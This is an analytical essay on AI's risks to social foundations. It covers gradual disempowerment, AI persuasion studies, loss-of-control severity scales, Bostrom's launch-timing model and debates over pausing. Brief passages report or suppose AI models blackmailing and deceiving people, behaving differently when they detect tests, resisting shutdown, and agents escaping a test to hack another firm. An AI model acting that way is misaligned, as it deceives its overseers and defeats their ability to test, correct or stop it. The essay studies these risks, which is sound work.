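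Researchers are again behind in studying how AI affects well-being. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies from 2010 to 2024, 768 of them on well-being. Social cohesion, which includes trust, misinformation and concentration of power, was among the most popular subjects, but 64% of the studies on it were conceptual, meaning they involved reasoning about the effects but no data collection. Hardly any studies were about how AI affects people's happiness or their ability to think.

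Uses of AI that each look harmless can add up to harm. Harris conceded on The Great Simplification that AI feels "incredibly beneficial" about 99% of the time, for example to someone who asks why her washing machine is broken. But suppose a job applicant uses a chatbot to write a better cover letter. She gains an advantage until every other applicant does the same. Employers then can learn nothing from the letters and stop reading them. An applicant can't escape this problem by writing her own letter, and a similar trap keeps students on TikTok.

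### How AI differs from social media

Companies sell AI to do work as well as to hold people's attention, and customers who use it for work can often check whether it does the job. A programmer finds out whether the code runs, and a firm loses money if its accounting software approves false invoices. Competition should therefore remove some faults that it would encourage in a chatbot companion. But competition also pushes firms to hand over more decisions to AI, a harm that social media never threatened on the same scale.

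AI developers also warn about their own products, as Amodei did in January 2026. Facebook's founders gave governments no comparable warning. Governments can use this one to act before AI becomes as hard to regulate as social media. But the companies are still building more capable models, so their warnings are weak evidence that they will behave better than social media companies did.

### Technology panics

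People have raised similar alarms before, including about radio. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children who listened to crime dramas on the radio or watched them at the cinema. She judged more than half of them severely addicted and compared many to alcoholics. Hardly anyone worries about radio today. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) uses Preston's study to show how closely fears about social media repeat older ones.

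Orben, a psychologist, describes a cycle in which people become alarmed about a new technology, often because of what it might do to children. Politicians take up the cause and leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no shared theory, so they start with the same basic questions asked about the last technology. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

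Acting on a panic can also achieve little. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring in laws restricting them. People remained as worried about the young as before, and politicians had found comics an easier target than poverty or bad schools.

A sceptic could say that fears about AI companions are like earlier fears about radio drama, which faded. This comparison is a good reason to distrust an alarming study of teenagers and chatbots until other researchers have replicated it. It is a weaker reason to dismiss fears about AI and government, since nobody thought radio could replace tax inspectors or soldiers. Nor does it show that all the earlier fears were mistaken, because people may have stopped worrying before anyone had settled the question.

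Orben doesn't conclude that governments should wait for proof. She calls strict precaution extreme because it neglects the benefits of technology. But she also cites the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's harms are plain, society has adapted to it and controlling it is slow and expensive. More recently, according to the University of Cambridge, she and a co-author warned in *Science* that research on digital harms, including those of AI, is too slow for companies to be held to account.

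### The gradual route

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry more about people whom nobody needs than about people whom companies want as users. Most criticism of social media concerns the second group.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't function without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so those in charge have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI does the work instead, those in charge have less reason to do this, even if every AI model does exactly what its owner asks.

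US workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI replaces workers, the money firms paid them will go to whoever owns the AI. Competition may push firms to replace people, since a company that requires human approval for every decision may lose to a faster rival. Expectations can also speed this up. If students think AI will soon do translation, fewer of them train as translators, and firms that can't find translators turn to AI sooner.

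Kulveit and colleagues think people could become richer and still lose influence. Suppose people direct 90 units of economic activity today and AI systems direct 10. If the human part grows by 3% a year and the AI part by 20%, after 20 years people direct about 163 units, 80% more than before, but AI systems direct 383, so the human share has fallen from 90% to 30%. In a worse case, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy, and ordinary people would struggle to afford food even though the economy appeared to be booming.

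Culture has also depended on people to believe ideas and pass them on, so a belief that ruined a community tended to disappear along with it. An idea that AI models write, spread and read could survive however much harm it did to people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted its remarks, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which would slip into the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The persona did little harm, but it spread because AI models could copy it easily.

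Governments need people's money and obedience. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from workers. A general strike would threaten most of its revenue. If AI raises revenue to $500 billion and workers contribute only $25 billion, the same strike would threaten 5%. Some oil states can already live on oil money, so they have less reason to listen to taxpayers. Governments also rely on police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated force might not refuse, and AI surveillance could stop the crowd from gathering.

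Voters might use the state to repair the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But people would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed them. If the state also protected people from harmful AI-made culture, it would gain power over what they read. In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Kulveit compares such answers to a shell game, because each moves the problem to another system that is coming to need people less. Companies can also spend their profits from AI on lobbying and advertising, which makes further automation easier.

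Kulveit and his co-authors think this loss of influence could become permanent and end in extinction, and they say nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it.

### Objections to the gradual route

The economic step has an obvious gap, because people who lose their wages may still own shares. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn something, governments can tax it. The critic expects a few owners and officials to end up with extreme power, and guesses that this is about ten times as likely as everybody being disempowered by AI that does what people want.

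Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. *Also very rough response*, a reply to the critic, argues that it is difficult to own a share of the whole economy through an index fund. Such a fund holds companies listed on a stock exchange, so its investors would miss any growth in private ones. Kulveit and colleagues also cite England's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. And most people own little to begin with, so it would hardly matter to them whether AI systems or a few hundred billionaires had taken their place.

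This dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. The critic thinks the gradual route requires misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't serve human interests. The reply defines aligned AI more narrowly, as AI that does what its developer wants and approves. Under that definition, aligned AI can still push people aside, for example by helping a ministry govern without consulting anyone.

A gradual process should also leave time to respond, perhaps with the help of AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and his co-authors describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and a society that slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He points out that people organise, go on strike and change their minds about new technologies. Drawing on the historian Alex Roland, he argues that technology creates options but people decide whether to take them.

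This is a strong criticism of anyone who treats the slide as inevitable. But strikes work because employers need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change. If they are right, effective resistance will get harder every year. Jedlička also warns that resistance can be dangerous, because fear of advanced AI could cause a violent social conflict before the AI exists, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

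*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* contains a different objection, that the theory assumes institutions now serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. Someone who lives under a corrupt government may think she has little influence to lose. She may also have the least chance of stopping AI from making that government worse.

So far there is little sign of the economic changes the theory predicts. Humlum and Vestergaard found hardly any effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Their finding doesn't refute the theory, which concerns much more capable AI, but the gradual route remains a forecast.

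### Courts, universities and the press

Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) think AI has already begun to damage civic institutions such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that institutions last because people inside them can question decisions, take responsibility for them and adapt the rules, and that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people from one another.

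An office that hears housing benefit appeals might start letting AI draft its rulings. Officials who stopped reading the files would gradually lose the skill to spot a bad ruling. Nobody would argue about what a rule is for, because the draft would already be complete. A tenant with an unusual case would never meet an official who might see that the rule needs changing. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Hartzog and Silbey don't think this harm necessarily comes from misuse, so better-behaved users would not prevent it.

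But the result depends on how the office uses AI. If tenants now wait a year for a hearing, an official who saves time on simple cases can spend that time on difficult ones. The office could also require officials to write their own reasons before they see the draft. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the article warmly but says that its criticism applies to generative AI, not to every possible kind of AI. A reviewer for Jotwell praises the article's focus on institutions but adds that even readers who are unenthusiastic about AI may find plenty to disagree with.

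Hartzog and Silbey's "death sentence" is a prediction, and researchers could test milder versions of it. They could compare how often higher courts overturn rulings from offices with and without AI, or check whether officials can still decide cases correctly when the software is down. Until someone runs such tests, the account of how institutions could decay is believable, but there is no evidence from it that they are dying.

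### AI persuasion

Researchers know more about whether AI can change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a person, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. A later experiment used professional canvassers.

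| Human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues | Shift in attitude (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost to it. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

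The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to short replies at human speed, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

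In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

However, most of the effect wore off. When the researchers followed up with participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

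The participants had also agreed to take part in a survey, and their conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long with a campaign's chatbot. If a party persuaded 2% of the electorate to do that and won over one in ten of them, it would gain 0.2% of the vote, enough to decide only a very close election. The developer of a chatbot that people already use every day for other reasons wouldn't have to attract them first. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could gain power by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if every party had equal access to the models.

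The experiments are good evidence that AI can be more persuasive in text than skilled people, but they don't measure harm to democracy. An accurate chatbot might leave voters better informed than a party leaflet. The finding about false claims is more troubling, because a free press and elections depend on people being able to find out when someone has misled them.

### Sudden damage

A large cyberattack, an engineered pandemic or an AI that nobody can control could do damage much faster than the harms described above. A virus could spread faster than manufacturers could produce a vaccine. An AI that was better than people at hacking and military strategy might resist attempts to switch it off. A cyberattack endangers a whole society mainly when many organisations share the same weakness. Suppose that each of ten banks has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance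 that all ten fail is about one in ten trillion. But if all ten run the same software, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that brings it down, the chance that they all fail together is 5%.

Harris told The Great Simplification that AI models have already blackmailed and deceived people in certain situations, and that some behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. If he is right, a model that passes a safety test may still misbehave afterwards.

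Suppose a developer tests how well its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can hack, and the agents escape from the test and break into another firm's computers. This would show that the developer couldn't contain its own agents. But if the firm noticed within days, the developer shut the agents down, and banks and hospitals kept working, it would be much weaker evidence that AI could cause a collapse.

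Tests in simulated networks are similarly limited. They can measure how often a model attacks targets nobody told it to attack, but not how well real defenders would respond or how long a country would need to recover if those defenders failed.

### What counts as a damaged foundation

Anyone who claims that AI is destroying what its benefits depend on needs a way to tell when this has happened. Otherwise, they could mistake any fraud or lost election for the start of a collapse.

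Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety research organisation, rank loss-of-control events by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. If the developer in the hacking example could stop its agents easily, the break-in would be a deviation. Harris's argument applies fully only to strict loss of control.

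Stix and colleagues leave out gradual disempowerment because it is too uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure it, but most of their indicators could also change for harmless reasons.

| Indicator from Kulveit and colleagues | Why a change might be worrying | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of GDP | Firms need people less | More people live on savings and shares |
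| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | Managers can no longer steer the firm | Managers can still reverse the decisions |
| Share of popular content that people create | Culture depends less on human creators | AI translates and adapts human work |
| Complexity of laws | Citizens need AI to understand their rights | Laws often grow longer without AI |

None of the indicators has a defined level at which the foundation has failed, and finding such tipping points remains a task for future research. A government could still watch for several indicators worsening together. If workers' share of GDP fell from 60% to 30% while voters kept replacing governments they disliked, people would have lost income but kept their power over the state. If elections also stopped changing policy, people would be losing that power too.

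Past recoveries suggest a more direct test. In March 1933, after panicking depositors had emptied many American banks, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for about a week and promised that only sound ones would reopen. Depositors then queued to put their money back. Trust returned within weeks, partly because the government could still inspect the banks and people still believed its promise.

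Political institutions usually take longer to recover. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both into democracies after two generations. Many people suffered in the meantime, and some died before they could vote, but the damage was not permanent.

In both kinds of recovery, those in charge needed something from ordinary people. Banks needed people's deposits, and governments that wanted economic growth needed educated workers. Kulveit and his co-authors fear that AI will remove this need. If it does, a society could lose its ability to recover well before anything visibly collapses. The most useful indicators may therefore be practical ones, such as whether a national strike still forces a government to negotiate, whether ministers obey a court that rules against them, and whether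 a hospital or tax office can still function for a week with its AI switched off.

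## What delay costs and what it buys

Finding out whether a hospital can run without its AI takes time, and making AI itself safer takes longer. Most people who want a delay for this work don't want to give up AI's benefits for good, so the choice is often between having them sooner and having them later. A delay harms some people far more than others. If a cure for a cancer arrives in 2045 instead of 2035, a patient who dies of that cancer in 2036 loses the years of life the cure would have given her, while someone born in 2044 is unaffected.

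Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. That is some 62 million a year, or nearly 0.8% of a population of 8 billion. If advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about as many deaths, on average, as a 0.8% risk of extinction. A planner who counted only the deaths of people now alive should therefore accept the delay if it lowered the extinction risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. The assumption favours speed, since no AI could prevent every death.

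### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom has long warned that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could wipe out humanity. He still takes the danger seriously, but he thinks critics are wrong to compare building it to Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play. He compares it to an operation for severe heart disease, which a patient may sensibly choose even though it could kill her, because the disease will kill her if she refuses. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

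In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With it, doctors could reverse ageing, and everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is roughly 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

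(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x can be as high as 97%. This is the earlier b/(1 + b) rule with a gain, b, of 34 times the life people can already expect.

The limit is so high because superintelligence is assumed to give people 1,400 years. If it gave them 60 years instead, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit on x would fall to 33%. Bostrom also considers the possibility that the extra years would be better. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case, but only from 97.1% to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case.

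The limit also depends on how much people care about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium value, the later centuries of a very long life count for almost nothing, and his formula for discounted life-years gives a limit of 44% instead of 97%. He also accepts that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so in his later models each extra year is worth slightly less than the one before. For comparison, the limit for Jones's planner is 29% when γ is 2 and AI doubles life expectancy.

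Some people share Jonas's doubt that very long lives are worth having. Bostrom calls one version of this doubt the "full cup" view, on which a life of about 70 years is complete and further years add little. He replies that old age seems unattractive now because it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value the next year of life highly, but it can't show how much anyone would value a thousandth year.

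### How long to wait

A patient can postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it, but may die while waiting. Bostrom's second model includes this trade-off. In the model, people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after it. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and shrinks at a rate r as safety research advances, so after t years it is p₀ × exp(−rt).

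Suppose the risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of it every year. Waiting a year cuts the risk to 45%, and 5% of 1,400 years is a gain of 70 years of life expectancy. But each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing an even chance of 1,400 more, which costs 17.5 years. Waiting is clearly better. By the time the risk is down to about 19%, another year would gain about 27 years and cost about 28. Counting the extra year that most people live while they wait, the two sides are equal, and it is time to launch. In general, the best delay is

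t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. These are the delays it gives for several starting risks:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 5% | none | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
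| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The model's best delays are longest when safety research makes moderate or slow progress. Very fast progress removes most of the danger within a year or two, so there is no need to wait longer. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk hardly changes. If safety research stopped completely, under the model it would be best to launch at once at any risk below 97%, which is hard to accept. Even when research continues, a lot of danger remains at the best launch date. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% of its current value each year, that date is nearly nine years away, and the chance that everyone dies is still 32%.

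The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At its death rate of 2.5% a year, 200 million people would die in the first year, about three times the actual number, because the model gives a child and a 90-year-old the same chance of dying. If we put the actual rate of about 0.8% into the example where research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the risk worth accepting drops from 19% to about 6%. The correction shrinks for longer delays, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older.

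### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to progress very rapidly in the first weeks or months after AGI is built, somewhat more slowly for about a year, and much more slowly later. His reason is that until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work. Once it exists, they can examine it directly, run it in a confined setting and use it to help with the research.

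He concludes that developers should be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they can build AGI and then pausing before they deploy it widely. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. In some, speeding up the earlier stage is also worthwhile because people reach the more productive stage that follows sooner.

The advice assumes that developers can stop once they have built the system, and that it is safe to keep undeployed. Neither assumption is certain. A company that has spent billions of dollars on an AI will be under great pressure to sell it, and a system that can resist its developers might do so while still in the laboratory. Bostrom himself warns that systems close to AGI could make the world more dangerous before anyone launches AGI, for example by spreading the ability to make bioweapons.

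Bostrom also considers a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the AI is but can test it. The developer starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 50%. The AI's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. If we ignore the safety work done in the meantime, one pass lowers the average risk to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. Launching early if the AI keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing is better than choosing a date in advance. But a very dangerous AI that could detect the tests might pass nearly every time, which would make a pass much weaker evidence of safety.

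A medical breakthrough that didn't depend on AGI would strengthen the case for waiting. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting 9.5 years at present death rates, because the rate would be a tenth of today's for the last 45 years.

### Objections to the model

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It counts only the interests of people who exist now, and he left those of possible future people for another paper. Some readers took the 97% as a level of risk he finds acceptable, and he replied that this description would be highly misleading. He meant only that, on those assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%.

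In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that these disclaimers let Bostrom publish an argument for rushing and then disown it as a calculation about one moral view. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to work out that view first, when a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the other paper is published. He fears that policymakers will take the results literally.

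Bostrom has answered similar criticism elsewhere. The person-affecting view isn't his overall view, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible one and so is worth examining separately. He adds that voters and governments already give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true of most politics, but it doesn't follow that voters wouldn't care whether such people ever exist.

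Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom counts how long and how well people live but largely ignores what else they want. He expects most people would think it mad to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom allows for people's concern for their grandchildren, which favours waiting, but he thinks younger people's concern for their parents and grandparents roughly cancels it. Häggström replies that this still leaves out people who, like him, care about later generations. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

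Another objection is that the long lives might not go to everyone. Suppose that only a tenth of humanity could afford rejuvenation and everybody else still had 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be (0.1 × 1,400) + (0.9 × 40) = 176 years, so the acceptable risk under the model would be as high as 77%. Yet nine people in ten would be risking their lives without any gain in life expectancy. Bostrom acknowledges that his simple model ignores distribution. He does conclude that the old, the sick and the poor should want an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait, and he argues that the best launch date is earlier if we give extra weight to the worst off. But this depends on the worst off getting the treatment, and he sets aside the question of who would benefit most.

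The model also treats every failure as death. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make an early launch look better. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) gives one reason it might spare people. An AI that wanted a steady supply of what people produce might tax them like a far-sighted dictator, because ruining them would leave it less to take later. But survivors in permanent servitude might consider their lives worse than death, in which case failure should count as less than zero and the acceptable risk should be lower.

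Another critic claims that following the model would mean postponing the launch forever. New people are always being born, so average remaining life stays at about 40 years. If a three-year wait is best today, the same wait should seemingly be best next year and every year after that. This objection fails against this version of the model because the best wait depends on the risk, which falls each year. In the example with a starting risk of 50% and a yearly fall of 10%, the best delay is 9.4 years today, 8.4 years if recalculated next year, and zero once the risk reaches 19%.

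People may still put off the launch forever if they don't follow the model. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps balking at the edge of cold water and resolving to go in a minute later. If the officials who set the date are always fairly young and healthy, every new group will have its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but that the danger is more serious if one company or international body controls the decision.

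### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2003. As he recalls in a footnote to the new paper, *Astronomical Waste* showed that even a very long delay in technology can be best on the impersonal view if it makes extinction less likely. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose only ten of those years, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain an expected 10 million.

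This comparison leaves out the chance that humanity goes extinct from another cause while it waits. Bostrom cites a model by Binder (2021) that includes it. In that model, humanity should keep waiting as long as another year improves the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the chance of some other catastrophe in that year. If the same AI starts with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, and all other threats together carry a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, humanity should wait about 38 years and launch when the risk is just under 1%. Bostrom's formula for people alive today gave a wait of 9.4 years and a launch risk of 19%. His wait is shorter because each person in his model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, while humanity's annual chance of extinction from other threats is only 0.1%.

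Most people probably don't hold either view entirely. They care more about themselves and their families than about strangers in the distant future, but they'd give up something to make sure humanity has a future. In the 9.4-year example, people alive today can expect to live about 910 more years on average. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait nearly 20 years, and the risk would fall from 19% to about 6%. So even modest concern for the future can double the delay, at least for a planner who accepts the 1,400-year figure.

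### Learning before adopting

Bostrom treats the launch as a single event, but most uses of AI spread from one industry to another, so people can learn from the first. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast a new technology should spread. In their model, every sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. Their example is a school system that comes to rely on AI models and can't drop them even after it is clear that they harm learning.

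The longer people go without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous and that, if it is, the disaster has a 10% chance of striking each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8%, and after 20 years to about 3%.

Suppose a school system would gain $10 million a year from AI tutors. If it adopted them and a disaster struck, there is a 50% chance that the schools couldn't go back, in which case the damage would total $2 billion. At first there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous and, if it is, a 10% chance of disaster each year, so the annual chance of disaster is 2%. The expected loss is then 0.02 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $20 million a year, which is more than the gain, so the schools should wait. Ten years without a disaster would make it less likely that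 AI is dangerous and lower the expected loss to about $8 million a year, so the schools should then switch. The more damage a disaster would do in a sector, the later that sector should switch. Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is usually best to adopt slowly at first and speed up only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

They also find that a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement increases the possible damage. It also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a short delay barely affects them. If people discount the future by 5% a year and output grows by 1%, the first year accounts for about 4% of the total value of all future output. If output grows by 4%, the first year accounts for only about 1%.

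Without regulation, firms will switch to AI too early, because they don't bear all the damage they cause. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. For example, an AI that floods social media with disinformation could be profitable for the platform even if it is terrible for democracy. In the model, taxes set separately for each sector would solve the problem. Where governments can't do that, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough may still help.

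These results depend on how people learn about dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people discover a danger at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. If people instead discover harms mainly by using AI, they learn little by waiting, and faster adoption can be better, especially where it is easy to reverse. The first schools to use AI tutors might discover harms within two years that the other schools would never have learned about by waiting. That would be a good reason to try the tutors in a few schools, but a much weaker reason to put them in every school at once.

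The model is also about the use of a technology whose quality improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it. It therefore gives governments a reason to keep AI out of courtrooms or power grids for a while. It is less relevant to an AI that escapes during development, because that AI could do damage before any sector adopted it.

### Growing out of danger

Waiting may itself be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress can make humanity safer in the long run, even if it adds to the danger at first. They distinguish state risk, which comes from having a certain level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing something new. A world in which many people can make a deadly virus but nobody can quickly make a vaccine has high state risk.

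Suppose humanity faces a 1% annual risk of extinction until it gets through such a period. Its chance of survival is about 61% if this takes 50 years, and about 78% if progress is twice as fast and it takes 25. If progress stops partway through, the 1% risk continues every year until humanity goes extinct. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that even returning to the technology of 1924 would give no lasting safety, because humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

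The argument works only if the danger eventually declines, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reason to expect that it will. As in Jones's models, people are willing to give up more for safety as they get richer, so the annual risk may rise for a time and then fall, as some kinds of pollution do when poor countries become rich. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier draft treated consumption as the source of the danger, when technology is a more plausible source. In the 2024 version they make the risk depend on technology, which they think meets his criticism. Thorstad also doubted that real societies would respond as well as the planner in the model, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that their result could be reversed if societies don't.

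Speed helps only a little in their own worked example. Humanity begins with an annual risk of 0.1% and about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed is much weaker for transition risk. If launching a superintelligence carries a 5% chance of extinction whenever it happens, launching it earlier doesn't reduce that chance. If haste makes the launch more dangerous, speed increases the total risk. They accept that speed can raise or lower risk, and say their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies. They also assume that all technology speeds up together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and humanity's chance of survival falls to zero. A race among AI companies could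 resemble that example if their models improve faster than anyone learns to control them.

In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against halting technology in general, but someone can accept it and still want to delay superintelligence while speeding up progress on vaccines.

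### Calls for a slower pace

The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI scenario *AI 2027*, has a shorter delay in mind. His plan, which he discussed in July 2026, would spread the change over more than the next few years and keep it reversible, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Change would still be fast, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s and the economy growing faster than any in history. If the plan put off superintelligence by eight or nine years, it would match the delay that Bostrom's formula gives for a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year. People can therefore share Bostrom's method and still want to slow down, if they think the danger is high and expect to reduce it steadily.

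Others who asked for a slower pace in 2026 include the signatories of the letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Dario Amodei, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei had sounded less patient in January, when he complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the people who warned about AI in 2023 and 2024 had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". Häggström read that essay as an argument for pressing ahead and objected to its closing words, "We have no time to lose."

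The most common objection to slowing down is that somebody else will carry on. Bostrom includes it in a long list of ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous companies, less cooperative countries or secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance suddenly when it ended, and people would have had less practice with weaker systems. If the pause came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse another when it mattered. Enforcing a worldwide ban could also require a powerful surveillance system, which might outlast its purpose.

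Suppose that the leading company's AI has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe and that a one-year pause would cut this to 6%. A careless rival, whose AI carries a 20% risk, may catch up during that year and launch first. If the chance of this is 50%, the total risk with the pause is (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.06), or 13%, so the leader would do better not to pause. If the chance is below about 29%, the pause lowers the total risk. A leader who is far ahead can stop for a while with less risk of being overtaken, and Bostrom thinks this is one of the least troublesome kinds of pause, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he adds that it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead amounts to a few months.

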